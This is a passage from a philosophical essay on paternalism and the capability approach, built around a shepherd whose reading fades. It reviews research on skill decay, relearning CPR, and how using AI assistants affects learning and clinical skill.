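Security gives a government a reason to act early, but not necessarily to make her learn to read. It could train a post office clerk to read letters aloud in confidence, so that she could still have her letters read if her husband died. This wouldn't take up her evening. Wolff and de-Shalit also leave room for her to decline. In *Disadvantage* (2007), they say that governments should provide "genuine opportunities for secure functionings", and they count an opportunity as genuine only if it is reasonable to expect the person to take it, given what she would have to sacrifice in other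 parts of her life. Their proposal therefore keeps part of both Sen's concern for options and Arneson's concern for results.

### Counting choice among the achievements

Marc Fleurbaey keeps choice in the theory by treating the exercise of choice as one of the things people achieve. He starts from Sen's refined functionings, which describe what a person does together with the alternatives she had. Robeyns sees this as a way to connect functionings and capabilities. A researcher can study only achievements, which are observable, and still learn something about people's options.

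The proposal handles the shepherd's history well. At thirty she didn't read, though she could have, and by forty-five she no longer could. A plain record of functionings would be the same at both ages, but a refined one shows that her position has got worse. The researcher still has to find out whether the shepherd can read, which takes a test as well as a diary of what she did that week.

A refined record doesn't settle how much the choice is worth compared with the reading. Suppose that reading is worth 10 points and having the choice is worth either 4 or 12:

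| Situation | Total if choice is worth 4 | Total if choice is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| She reads, and could stop | 14 | 22 |
| She could read, but doesn't | 4 | 12 |
| Officials make her read | 10 | 10 |
| She can't read | 0 | 0 |

If choice is worth 4, a government has a reason to make the shepherd read at thirty, since forced reading is worth 10, but if choice is worth 12, it has a reason to leave her alone. A higher value for choice also makes losing the ability to read worse. Her total then falls by 12 rather than 4, and in both columns forced reading is better than being unable to read. Valuing choice more therefore doesn't reliably protect her from compulsion, because the capability she is losing is itself a source of choice, so that protection has to come from respect for her decision.

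### Does the right mixture depend on the purpose?

Robeyns (2016) defends functionings as a possible target more generally in *Capabilitarianism*, where she describes the capability approach as a fixed core surrounded by modules. Every capability theory has to attend to what people are able to do and be, or to what they actually do and are. Each theorist fills in the modules, such as the theory's purpose, its view of human beings and any further moral principles. Whether to count capabilities, functionings or both depends on those choices, so a theory that includes some paternalism can still be a capability theory.

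One of the modules concerns human nature. Nussbaum says that the capability approach is not a theory of human nature, but Robeyns replies that Nussbaum's version contains an implicit one, which leaves out people's systematic mistakes in choosing. Robeyns expects any paternalism that these mistakes justify to be modest. It would apply more readily to a man who keeps meaning to join the reading group but never does than to the shepherd, who has made up her mind.

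Another reason to collect information about functionings is that people's options depend on each other. Robeyns describes two spouses who could each take a demanding job, so long as the other looks after their small children. Each spouse has the capability when considered separately, but at most one of them can use it, so she suggests also looking at what people have achieved. Collecting this information doesn't require anyone to overrule either spouse.

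She concludes that there are sound reasons to focus on capabilities, to focus on functionings and to mix the two. This seems right as a description of the approach. A statistical office that wants to know how many adults can read should test them, and a charity evaluating its own reading groups will want to know whether anyone reads more afterwards. A court interpreting a constitution may have good reason to ask only about opportunities.

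But if officials force the shepherd to attend a class, her complaint is about what they did to her, and they don't answer it by saying that their theory was built for another purpose. The flexibility Robeyns defends shows that a capability theorist can aim at functionings without contradiction. It can't show that a particular use of force is justified, and Robeyns doesn't claim that it does. Even her argument from reciprocity wouldn't apply if the shepherd claims no benefits.

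### From being able to function to being in control

Begon wants to remove the approved functionings from the definition of a capability. She defines a capability as an opportunity to exercise control in some central domain of life, such as bodily health, sexuality or relationships. Citizens then need to agree only about which parts of life a person should control if she is to live with dignity, not about which functionings a dignified life contains.

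The difference is clearest for people who can't perform a functioning on Nussbaum's list and don't miss it. The list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction. A celibate monk can have that opportunity and decline it, but Begon argues that at least some asexual people can't have it at all, however the law treats them, because they feel no sexual desire. Nussbaum could propose that doctors offer a treatment, which nobody would have to accept, but Begon objects to the reason for offering it. If the government provides the treatment because a dignified life requires the opportunity for sexual satisfaction, it tells people who are content without it that their lives lack something important. But an asexual person can value control over her sexual life as much as anyone, including the power to stay out of sexual relationships and to have other people understand why.

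Defining capabilities as control can also change what people are entitled to. If hearing is the valuable functioning, the obvious help for a deaf woman is a cochlear implant, which she may refuse. Begon thinks that if she is entitled to control over her sensory experience and the rest of her life, she has a claim to a wider range of help, such as schooling in a suitable medium, interpreters and traffic signals she can see. The implant may still be one of the options, but someone who doesn't want it has other help to choose from.

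Someone who doesn't value a listed functioning is an easier case. Claassen and the philosopher Marcus Düwell imagine a "Humourless Warrior", who has no capacity for humour and likes to use force. Nussbaum's list protects laughter and play, so he seems to pay for other people's fun and get nothing himself. Begon thinks Nussbaum has a partial answer, because the Warrior might admit that laughter matters in other people's lives. On Begon's own account, he also gets control over his recreation, which he wants. If he spends it boxing with willing opponents, the government might support his club with a tax break.

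This doesn't entitle people to whatever they would like most. Begon would let a patient choose from several kinds of treatment, including ones that leave him unhealthy by most people's standards, but she wouldn't give him the treatment's cash value to spend on a Stradivarius. She follows Nussbaum in thinking that justice concerns some parts of life more than others.

Somebody still has to decide which parts, and Begon grants that we can pick out the important domains only by thinking about the valuable things people might do in them. So Carter's complaint about ranking functionings still applies, but in a weaker form, because a religious conservative and an advocate of free love can agree that sexuality is important while agreeing on almost nothing else about it. Begon wants people with varied experiences and abilities to help define the domains, and to revise the definitions when they turn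 out to exclude somebody.

Begon's version is also more permissive than Nussbaum's. She accepts that competent adults may use their control over their bodies to have a healthy limb removed, and counts this as an advantage of a liberal theory. Anyone who rejects that conclusion will want the government to keep some view about which functionings are good for people, and will have to defend the resulting paternalism.

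### How can choice matter if people benefit passively?

If capabilities are forms of control, Cohen's objection becomes more pressing, since control seems even more athletic than ability. In a thesis chapter titled "Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being", Begon answers that a theory of justice doesn't have to be a theory of well-being. The residents of a malarial region may become better off without doing anything, but a government may still owe them control over the decisions that affect them. A resident can have a say in whether the government sprays her village, and with what, even though she can't decide alone whether the region's mosquitoes survive.

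This answers Cohen if he is objecting to an account of what makes lives go well. A welfarist will ask why governments should aim at control when well-being is what makes people's lives better. Begon can reply that justice is partly about who decides, but that reply brings back the disagreement with Arneson. Neither Begon nor Arneson can settle it by describing how people benefit from insecticide.

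Serena Olsaretti also defends the capability approach against Cohen, but with an account of well-being. In *Endorsement and Freedom in Amartya Sen's Capability Approach* (2005), she relies on the condition that a valuable functioning improves a person's life only if that person endorses it. A resident who is glad to be rid of malaria endorses her good health, even though she did nothing to bring it about, so well-being doesn't have to be athletic. Freedom still matters to well-being because force tends to undermine endorsement.

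Babies are a difficulty for this view, since milk is good for a baby who can't endorse anything. Olsaretti would presumably have to restrict the condition to people who can endorse things, or apply it only to some benefits. The proposal works better in the shepherd's case. If officials make her read aloud every Tuesday and she hates it, the reading itself adds nothing to her well-being. But the practice keeps up her skill, and years later she may be delighted to read a letter from her granddaughter. So although the endorsement condition gives us a reason not to count the Tuesday readings as a benefit, a paternalist can still defend them as a burden worth imposing for the sake of a later benefit that she will endorse.

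### Asking for less

Claassen accepts that capability theories require some functionings, and concludes, in words Robeyns quotes, that any such theory "will have to confront the issue of paternalism". But a theorist can limit how much she requires by lowering the thresholds, shortening the list, or holding people responsible for more of their own losses.

A lower threshold requires less practice. If the shepherd has to be able to read a tenancy agreement, she may need regular practice for the rest of her life. If she only has to recognise "poison" on a drum and her own name on an envelope, her ordinary work may keep her above the threshold. But a government can then meet its duty to her while she still cannot understand most of her post.

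A shorter list leaves fewer ways for one capability to depend on another. Halving Nussbaum's list of ten would cut the possible links from ninety to twenty and give officials fewer excuses for requiring a functioning. But anyone who needs a capability that is no longer on the list, such as play, would lose a claim that Nussbaum would have given her.

The most direct way to deal with the shepherd's case is to hold her responsible for her loss. This amounts to the whole-life reply, because she had the reading group and so the government has no unmet duty that could justify compelling her. But if the government keeps the class open in case she changes her mind at fifty, it might spend some of its limited money on people who have already turned down the same help.

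Each limit needs a principle behind it, or it will seem designed only to avoid an objection. Claassen offers one in *Capabilities in a Just Society* (2018), arguing that justice protects the capabilities people need for *navigational agency*. He contrasts this with the agency of someone who takes part in a social practice and follows its rules. A navigational agent can also take up a practice, leave it for another, or try to change it.

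The shepherd is an excellent participant in sheep farming, since she knows the market, the weather and her neighbours' flocks. But if wool prices collapse or her marriage ends, she may need to retrain, rent a flat and deal with an employment office. In a society that relies on written forms, she will find each of these hard if she can't read. Claassen can therefore justify keeping literacy on the list whether or not reading enriches anyone's life, though it would be much harder to justify including laughter this way.

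His argument for agency draws partly on the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth. Begon reports that Claassen and Düwell follow Gewirth in wanting to protect only the capabilities essential for agency. The argument is roughly that anyone who pursues a goal has to value what she needs in order to act, so she can't consistently call agency worthless. This is a way to justify a list of capabilities without first agreeing on the good life. But the shepherd can accept the argument and still ask how much agency she has to want. She needs some ability to act to look after her sheep. It doesn't follow that she must want the ability to leave them, still less that officials may make her keep that ability.

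Begon, by contrast, thinks a capability theory can include people with unusual needs and values without shortening its list of capabilities, so long as it doesn't specify in advance what people should do with each one.

### Does control escape the need for practice?

Whether the shepherd has lost a capability on Begon's account depends on how broadly we define the domain. She has no control left in the domain of reading, but she may have kept quite a lot in the wider domain of communication and access to information, since she can telephone, listen to the radio and ask someone to read to her. The wider domain fits Begon's approach better, because a domain called "reading" would bring back a single approved functioning. Begon's treatment of deafness suggests that the government would owe the shepherd reading classes if she wants them, but also a clerk to go through forms with her aloud and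 spoken versions of public notices.

So redefining capabilities does reduce the practice problem, because when several skills can serve the same domain, a person can lose one and still keep control. But the substitutes are imperfect. The shepherd can't read a letter in private, so if her sister writes to warn her about her husband's debts, he will read the warning out to her.

To stay in control without reading, she also needs the skills to notice when a letter is important, judge whom she can trust to read it, ask the right questions, suspect when somebody has left something out, and decide what to do. Austin describes practical reason as an "activation factor" that turns capabilities into functionings. If the shepherd lost the habit of reasoning about her own affairs, she could have little control over them even with a clerk, a telephone and a free class available. People presumably acquire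 and keep such habits partly by practising them.

The practice problem therefore applies to the more general skills that control requires, rather than to reading. This is an improvement if ordinary life keeps those skills in use. The shepherd bargains over prices, chooses when to move the flock and decides whether to call the vet, so she reasons about her own affairs every day without anybody telling her to. She could go twenty years without reading much more easily than without making a decision. The change would do much less for a woman whose husband made all her decisions and read all her letters for her.

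Suppose the shepherd's life did become like that, and she had voluntarily let it happen. Begon says people may use their control to choose a life that makes little active use of it, and that we need not assume anyone should "maintain their autonomy over time". On her view, autonomy matters because it lets people live by their own idea of a good life, which may include leaving decisions to someone else. So a government that followed Begon would not make the shepherd practise reading or deciding.

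This permission does more than the redefinition to keep Begon's theory from becoming paternalist when skills lapse. If she required governments to make sure that everyone still had control at sixty, she would face the same dilemma about control that Nussbaum faces about literacy. Nussbaum could give competent adults the same permission without redefining capabilities if she stopped guaranteeing adults a threshold, which Begon can't guarantee either.

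## Whether encouragement and refusals of help are paternalist

Claassen remarks that a government can encourage a functioning without requiring it. If it worries about the shepherd's reading, it could encourage her to attend a class rather than leave her alone or force her to go. Most forms of encouragement leave the person free to refuse, so they aren't paternalist on the narrow definition. The shepherd may still feel that officials are managing her. When nobody uses compulsion, whether this amounts to a complaint of paternalism depends on which philosopher's definition one uses.

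### Three definitions applied to the same cases

Gerald Dworkin's definition in *Paternalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) is wider than the working definition because it covers interference with a person's autonomy as well as her liberty. A doctor who lies to a patient to spare her distress may not have stopped her from doing anything, but Dworkin lists lying among the clear cases.

The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2000), in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation*, thinks paternalism is wrong because it takes over someone else's decisions. On her definition, one person acts paternalistically towards another when she substitutes her judgement or agency for his, in a matter that is legitimately his to control, because she regards hers as better. Begon explains that whether an act is paternalistic then depends on its motive, and the person's own welfare need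 not be at stake. Shiffrin imagines a park ranger who forbids a hiker to climb a dangerous route because the hiker's death would devastate her husband. On the narrow definition, the ranger is protecting a third party, but Shiffrin thinks he is treating the hiker paternalistically because how she conducts her marriage is up to her.

Suppose the county intervenes when the shepherd is forty and can still read a short letter with effort. It acts for her good, without her consent, because it thinks it knows better than she does how much her reading matters. The table starts with the steps that interfere least.

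| Means | What the county does | Interference with liberty? | Paternalist on Dworkin's definition? | Paternalist on Shiffrin's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free offer | Opens a weekly reading group | No | No | No, unless she has asked not to have the option |
| Information | Explains on local radio that reading gets worse without practice | No | No | No |
| Default | Books her a place, which she can cancel by telephone | No | Only if it undermines her autonomy | Yes, if it relies on her inertia to get round her judgement |
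| Incentive | Gives her a £20 voucher for each session | No | Probably not | Arguable |
| Condition | Pays her winter fodder grant only if she attends | Only if she was already entitled to the grant | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of help | Tells the post office clerk to stop reading her letters to her | Only if she has a right to the help | Unclear | Yes |
| Compulsion | Fines her if she stays away | Yes | Yes | Yes |

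Giving people information isn't paternalist on any of the three definitions because, in Begon's words, persuasion shows "an appropriate respect" for a person's agency. A free offer is rarely paternalist either, but Shiffrin allows an exception. Suppose a man who struggles with drink asks his host not to offer him wine, and the host offers it anyway because he thinks the temptation will strengthen his guest's character. On Shiffrin's view the host is being paternalist, so a person can be paternalist even by adding to someone's options. This wouldn't make a reading group that is open to the whole valley paternalist.

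The order of the steps is only rough. The shepherd loses £600 by staying at home if the county has always paid every sheep farmer that sum each winter and now pays it only to those who attend the group, but she loses nothing she had before if the payment is new. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club* lists other questions to ask besides whether an intervention is coercive, including whether the person affected invited it and whether the person intervening has a monopoly. If the clerk is the only person in the valley who could read her a letter in confidence, his refusal may put more pressure on her than a £10 fine would.

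### Defaults and incentives

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word *nudge* for any way of presenting choices that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. In one of their early examples, many employees never get round to joining a pension plan, but more of them save if their employer enrols them automatically and lets them leave. Thaler and Sunstein call their position "libertarian paternalism". Dworkin observes that replacing "paternalism" with "benevolence" in this label would lose nothing important, since a warning on a cigarette packet, which Thaler and Sunstein also count as a nudge, interferes with nobody's liberty or autonomy.

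A default works for pensions because the money goes in while the employee does nothing, but it works badly for reading practice. If the county books the shepherd a place in the reading group and she does nothing, she stays at home. To make use of her inertia, the county would have to change the default at the post office. The clerk could hand over each letter and read it aloud only if the shepherd asked. She would lose very little, and on some days she would probably just read the letter herself.

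This might still limit her autonomy if it worked only because she hadn't noticed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if, on learning about it, she would reject it and it would stop affecting her choices. The clerk can avoid this by telling her what he is doing and why. Openness may not weaken a default. The encyclopedia cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default was no less effective when the researchers explained that they had chosen it because defaults usually work.

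Openness doesn't answer Shiffrin, because it doesn't change the motive. *Identity Threat* applies her idea to Tina, who believes Ursula would be better off at a college called Cachet than at one called Middling, and considers several plans for steering her there. According to the paper, Ursula has some reason to resent whichever plan Tina adopts, even if Tina means well and is right about the colleges, because the choice will be less fully Ursula's own.

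Resentment is an uncertain guide, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the left mostly supported nudges when the examples were liberal policies and opposed them when the examples were conservative, while people on the right did the reverse. Also, unlike Tina, a county has to set some default for everyone who uses the post office. If it chooses the one most customers would want, it hasn't passed judgement on the shepherd in particular.

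Thaler and Sunstein say they steer people only towards goals those people already have. The shepherd would rather be with her dogs than read, so a county that nudges her towards reading can't claim to serve her goals unless it finds another goal of hers that reading would help her achieve.

An incentive leaves more of the decision to her, since it adds a consideration and lets her weigh it. The usual worry about incentives is that people act for the wrong reason, as when adults pay children to read. This hardly matters if the county only wants to maintain her reading skill, because an hour's practice for a voucher helps as much as an hour's practice for pleasure. It would matter if the county wanted her to practise thinking for herself. A default that works because she leaves things as they are gives her no practice in weighing reasons, and if it turns out well, it may strengthen the habit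 of not weighing them.

Even when encouragement isn't paternalist, it departs from the standard move of promoting capabilities and leaving functionings to the person. A voucher rewards the shepherd for reading rather than for being able to read. The county can say it promotes reading only for the sake of the capability, but it can no longer say it leaves it entirely to her whether she reads.

### The friend who won't help with the shelves

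Shiffrin describes a case with the same structure as the practice problem. Someone wants help building shelves, and his friend refuses because he thinks learning carpentry would be good for him. The friend is trying to give him a capability by withholding help that would let him do without it. Begon agrees with Shiffrin that this refusal is paternalist.

On the narrow definition, the friend's refusal to help isn't paternalist, because the man can still build the shelves alone, pay a carpenter or leave his books on the floor. Dworkin's definition covers omissions only if they interfere with liberty or autonomy, and some of his own examples suggest that this refusal might not. In one, a father who doubts his daughter's financial sense leaves her share of his money to another of his children, with instructions to use it in her best interests. Dworkin sees no interference with her liberty or,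 on most conceptions, her autonomy, because she had no legal claim to the money. The man has no claim to his friend's help either.

A capability theorist can't dismiss the refusal so easily, because help from other people is one of the things that turn goods into capabilities. The man has planks, but he can only have shelves by Sunday if a competent friend helps him. On Sen's accounting, a friend who refuses reduces what the man can do, even though he doesn't stop him from doing anything. The friend accepts this reduction in the hope that the man will be able to do more later, as a government does when it compels practice. This doesn't make the refusal wrong, since nobody could live a life of her own if she had to supply every capability her friends might want.

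The friend may aim only at a capability, not caring whether the man ever builds anything again as long as he could. If Shiffrin is right, the friend has still decided on the man's behalf that learning carpentry is worth a weekend, and so is still being paternalist. Someone who accepts her definition must therefore conclude that aiming at capabilities rather than functionings doesn't by itself keep a person or a government from being paternalist.

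The same refusal isn't paternalist if the friend refuses because he has worked six night shifts and wants to sleep, or because he has helped three weekends in a row and thinks it is the man's brother's turn. He is then deciding how to use his own time, which is his to control. Begon says the same about a ranger who closes the route because he doesn't want to have to rescue the hiker.

A friend who refuses to help might reply that he has no duty to. This is a weaker defence than citing tiredness or fairness, because having no duty to help isn't a reason for refusing. It means only that he is within his rights, and Begon stresses that people can act within their rights and still be paternalist. The friend may be right that he owes the man nothing and still be withholding help to teach him a lesson.

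Motives are often mixed. The friend may be tired and also think that carpentry would do the man good. One test is whether he would still have refused if the man had been a trained carpenter with a bad back. If so, tiredness was enough to explain the refusal, and if not, his wish for the man to learn carpentry made the difference. Under Dworkin's condition that the person acts *only* for the other's good, the refusal would not be paternalist if the friend had any other motive, but Dworkin himself asks whether the condition is too strong.

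The post office can also have its own reasons to stop helping. If the clerk spends ten minutes on each of the shepherd's letters while eight people queue behind her, he may fairly stop. But officials can easily present a refusal meant to teach her a lesson as a way to save resources. The county may also owe her the help, as it seems to on Begon's account of capabilities as control. If it does, withdrawing the help takes away something she has a claim to, and the other two definitions give her more support.

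Someone might accept Shiffrin's definition and still think the friend has done nothing terrible. Begon suggests that paternalism may be a valuable part of some close relationships, where people expect each other to be weak-willed, although she thinks governments should avoid it. The friend knows the man well and has to face him on Saturday evening, whereas the county knows the shepherd mainly from a form, and she can't easily find another county. How serious a refusal is also depends on where else the person could get help, regardless of whether a friend, a clerk or a piece of software refuses.

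The friend could also have said he thought the man should learn carpentry, and offered to teach him. If the man accepted, they could build the shelves together without the friend taking over the man's decision.

### What kind of consent removes the charge?

Suppose that in January the shepherd asks the clerk not to read her any letter until she has tried it herself for ten minutes. When she hands him one in March, he waits. His waiting is not paternalist on Shiffrin's definition, because he is acting on her judgement rather than replacing it with his own. Nor is it paternalist on Dworkin's, which applies only where consent is missing, because she asked him in advance to wait. Some employers similarly ask employees to commit now to saving part of their future pay rises.

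The difficulty comes when she changes her mind. If she told the clerk in January to ignore her grumbling, and she grumbles in March, he can reasonably keep refusing to help for the rest of the ten minutes, because she foresaw this. He can't if the letter is about a hospital appointment that afternoon, which she didn't foresee, or if she tells him calmly that she has given up on the idea. If he still refused after that, he would be enforcing a view of her good that she no longer holds. A soft paternalist might ask her to confirm the decision the next morning, but would then have to accept it.

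A standing preference avoids most of this conflict if she can withdraw it whenever she likes. The clerk could also avoid the charge of paternalism by asking her each time whether she wants to try the letter first, as long as she knows she can end the arrangement and can do so without embarrassment or trouble.

But she has to agree to the means, not only the goal. Begon gives the example of someone who hides a smoker's cigarettes without permission. On Shiffrin's definition this is paternalist even if the smoker has said she wants to stop, because the person hiding them distrusts her ability to do it. Similarly, if the shepherd remarks that she wishes she read more, she hasn't authorised anyone to stop helping her with her post. Silence doesn't authorise it either. Defaults work largely because people leave things as they are, so an official can't treat her failure to cancel as approval.

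Officials who have neither a person's request nor her standing agreement may say that she *would* agree if she thought about it properly. In *Paternalism*, first published in 1972, Dworkin argues that rational people would agree to some restrictions on conduct that affects only themselves. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he used hypothetical consent to separate justified from unjustified paternalism. For example, we might all accept a seat-belt law because we know we tend to undervalue future benefits.

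This is the weakest of the three kinds of consent. Dworkin uses it to argue that some paternalism is justified, so an official who relies on his argument has conceded that the policy is paternalist. It is also the easiest kind to claim, because the official supplies the answer himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the test as what we would agree to with "suitable knowledge and suitable motivation". If suitable motivation means that the shepherd would agree if she cared more about reading, the official is describing someone with different priorities. If it means that she would agree given what she cares about now, her preference for the dogs is evidence against him, and he could ask her.

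Asking a person what she wants matters even when others would guess her answer correctly. Begon describes a doctor who fears that his patient will refuse an operation, and so performs it before she regains consciousness. Begon counts this as paternalist even if the patient would have agreed, because the doctor has prevented her from deciding. Relying on hypothetical consent is more defensible when nobody can ask the person and the decision can't wait, as when an unconscious patient is bleeding to death. The shepherd is awake, and her ability to read will fade slowly enough for the county to send someone to ask her.

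## How much practice capabilities need

The faster the shepherd's reading fades, the sooner the county has to ask her. The dilemma for the standard move also depends on how fast skills fade, because it assumes that adults lose capabilities they don't practise. Psychologists have measured how fast people lose skills they don't use, and more recent experiments test what happens when AI does the work that would have given someone practice.

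### How fast unused skills fade

In a typical study of forgetting, people learn a task, go weeks or months without practice, and are then tested again. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on skills that involve some movement. After about six and a half months without practice, people had lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training. They took about thirteen months to lose half of the speed they had gained.

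In the invented model, the baker's Norwegian halved in about three months. If it had faded as slowly as accuracy did in these studies, it would have taken six and a half months to fall from 40 points to 20, and about half an hour of practice a week would have kept it there.

But speaking Norwegian to a landlord is mostly a mental skill, and people may lose those faster. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles and found that people lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would then do worse than about 92% of the group had done when training ended. The baker has an advantage over these volunteers because she used her Norwegian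 for years before she stopped, but we can't tell from the averages how much that protects her.

A little regular practice can improve a skill and maintain it. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in children's resuscitation, describes a trial with 87 health workers in Canada. One group practised cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) at least once a month on equipment that gave them feedback, and the other had conventional training. Most of the first group kept to the schedule. The group had improved after three months and kept the improvement at twelve, when it gave excellent CPR significantly more often than the other group. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* also found that people retain more from spaced sessions than from a single one, though many of the studies it reviewed followed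 people only briefly and several had a moderate to high risk of bias.

Some people get this practice at work. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses* compared nurses on general wards with nurses in critical care, who presumably see more cardiac arrests. On the general wards, knowledge scores were significantly higher at the first reassessment than at later ones, but in critical care the differences were not significant. The design can't show how any individual nurse's skill changed, but we would expect this result if the job keeps nurses in practice.

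So adults seem to need practice to keep many of their skills, but perhaps not much, and their ordinary lives may supply it. The dilemma is therefore most serious for skills that people rarely use but may suddenly need. Reading is such a skill for the shepherd, though not for most people.

### Getting a skill back

The whole-life reply is much easier to accept if people can regain a lapsed skill. CPR is a useful test case because many people learn it once and then never use it.

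Children who learn CPR at school seem to keep their skills for at least two to four months, according to *Skill retention after school-based CPR training*, which combined twelve randomised trials with six other studies. The results after six to eight months were less clear, and the declines were not statistically significant.

Over several years the loss looks much worse. In Germany, people have to take a first-aid course before they can get a driving licence. In *Keeping Bystanders Active*, Maaß, Sense and colleagues (2019) asked 99 students aged 18 to 27, who had held German licences for nearly four years on average, to resuscitate a manikin. Only 2% met the European guidelines, and half scored zero. Although 91% put their hands in the right place, only 5% opened the airway.

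The students then watched a video of just under six minutes and practised chest compressions and rescue breaths for a minute each. After that, 81% met the guidelines. A trainer corrected those who still needed help, and 45 minutes later 96% met them.

This doesn't show that people relearn CPR faster than they first learned it. Everyone in the study had taken the course, so we don't know how well complete beginners would have done after the same video. The researchers also didn't test the students at the end of the original course, and some may never have been competent. Maaß and colleagues do cite earlier work in which people with previous training relearned more effectively. If that is generally true, it also makes forgetting harder to measure, a problem that *Procedural skill retention and decay* raises. A person who has several attempts at a test may relearn the task while taking it, and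 a researcher who averages the attempts will then underestimate how much the person had forgotten.

For a skill like CPR, the whole-life reply doesn't depend on the comparison with beginners. If an adult can recover the skill in ten minutes, it hardly matters whether a beginner would need ten minutes or an hour. The comparison matters much more for skills that take years to learn. If the shepherd's schooling lets her relearn faster than a beginner, she might be reading letters again after a winter of classes. Otherwise, she would have to repeat several years of primary school in middle age, and few people would call that a real opportunity.

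Even ten minutes is too long when a man has collapsed on the pavement. But a law that made drivers repeat the course every few years would mainly protect other people, so it wouldn't be paternalist.

### Learning a skill with AI's help

People also need practice to acquire a skill in the first place, and a chatbot that does their exercises may deprive them of that practice. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this on school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the study involved nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot. Another used a tutoring version, designed with teachers' input, that gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

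PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that, during practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without one, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. The researchers then gave everyone an exam without the chatbots. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot, often by asking it for solutions and copying them, scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI, so its hints prevented the harm but did not make students better at mathematics, despite the large gains in practice.

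These were children, and Nussbaum is willing to require children to practice anyway. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults. Shen did the research as a fellow at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Tamkin did it as an employee there. They gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python package none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

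The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27.) They also weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and the typical programmer with AI only one, so programmers using the assistant may have missed mistakes they would have learned from.

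Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested adults on fractions, which they had already learned. In the first experiment, participants worked through twelve problems, and some of the participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

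This gap was probably an overestimate, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying from the AI. In a second experiment with 585 people, they instead used a test taken beforehand without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

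A quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to do fractions, so the participants with AI more likely missed some useful practice, or got used to quick answers and stopped trying, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so skipping a hard fraction may also have been sensible.

One experiment found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards than the others, who averaged about 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and their unaided essays were better written and more relevant to the question. AI access also led to more cheating on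 the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

The instructions may explain part of the contrast with the programmers. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as possible and paid them all the same, while Contractor and Reyes told students to work as they would on a college assignment and paid them according to how well they did. AI took over some of the students' writing, which the knowledge test didn't measure, so they spent 12% less time on it and 10% more time reading and searching, which the test did measure. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the students' own writing improved too.

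None of these experiments shows a lasting loss. Shen and Tamkin tested people within about an hour, as did Liu and colleagues. Bastani and colleagues measured what students could do once the chatbot was gone, but did not check whether they had caught up by the following year. The longest follow-up, after one week, showed a gain.

### Does it matter how people use the tool?

People who used AI in different ways learned very different amounts. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who only asked the assistant to explain concepts, or asked for explanations along with code, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz. Those who left most of the coding or debugging to it averaged between 24% and 39%. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people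 without AI. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI as a tutor kept their gains on the knowledge test, while those who had it write for them wrote no better essays a week later.

But people chose how to use the tool, and curious people may both ask for explanations and learn more. There is a sign of this in Liu and colleagues' results. People who had access to the assistant but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group solved only 77%. Neither group used AI, so the people who ignored the assistant were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The groups within Shen and Tamkin's study also have only two to seven programmers each.

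The Turkish experiment is better evidence because the researchers decided who got hints and who got answers. It suggests that the form of the help matters, at least for teenagers learning mathematics. A government worried about lost practice may therefore have options besides letting people use AI or stopping them.

### Keeping a skill that AI exercises

The dilemma is mainly about adults who already have a capability, so studies of experienced professionals are more directly relevant. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Some doctors now use software that marks suspected polyps on the screen.

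*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of polyp, in 28.4% of the examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The review warns that the study was not randomised, so the patients or the season may also have changed between the two periods.

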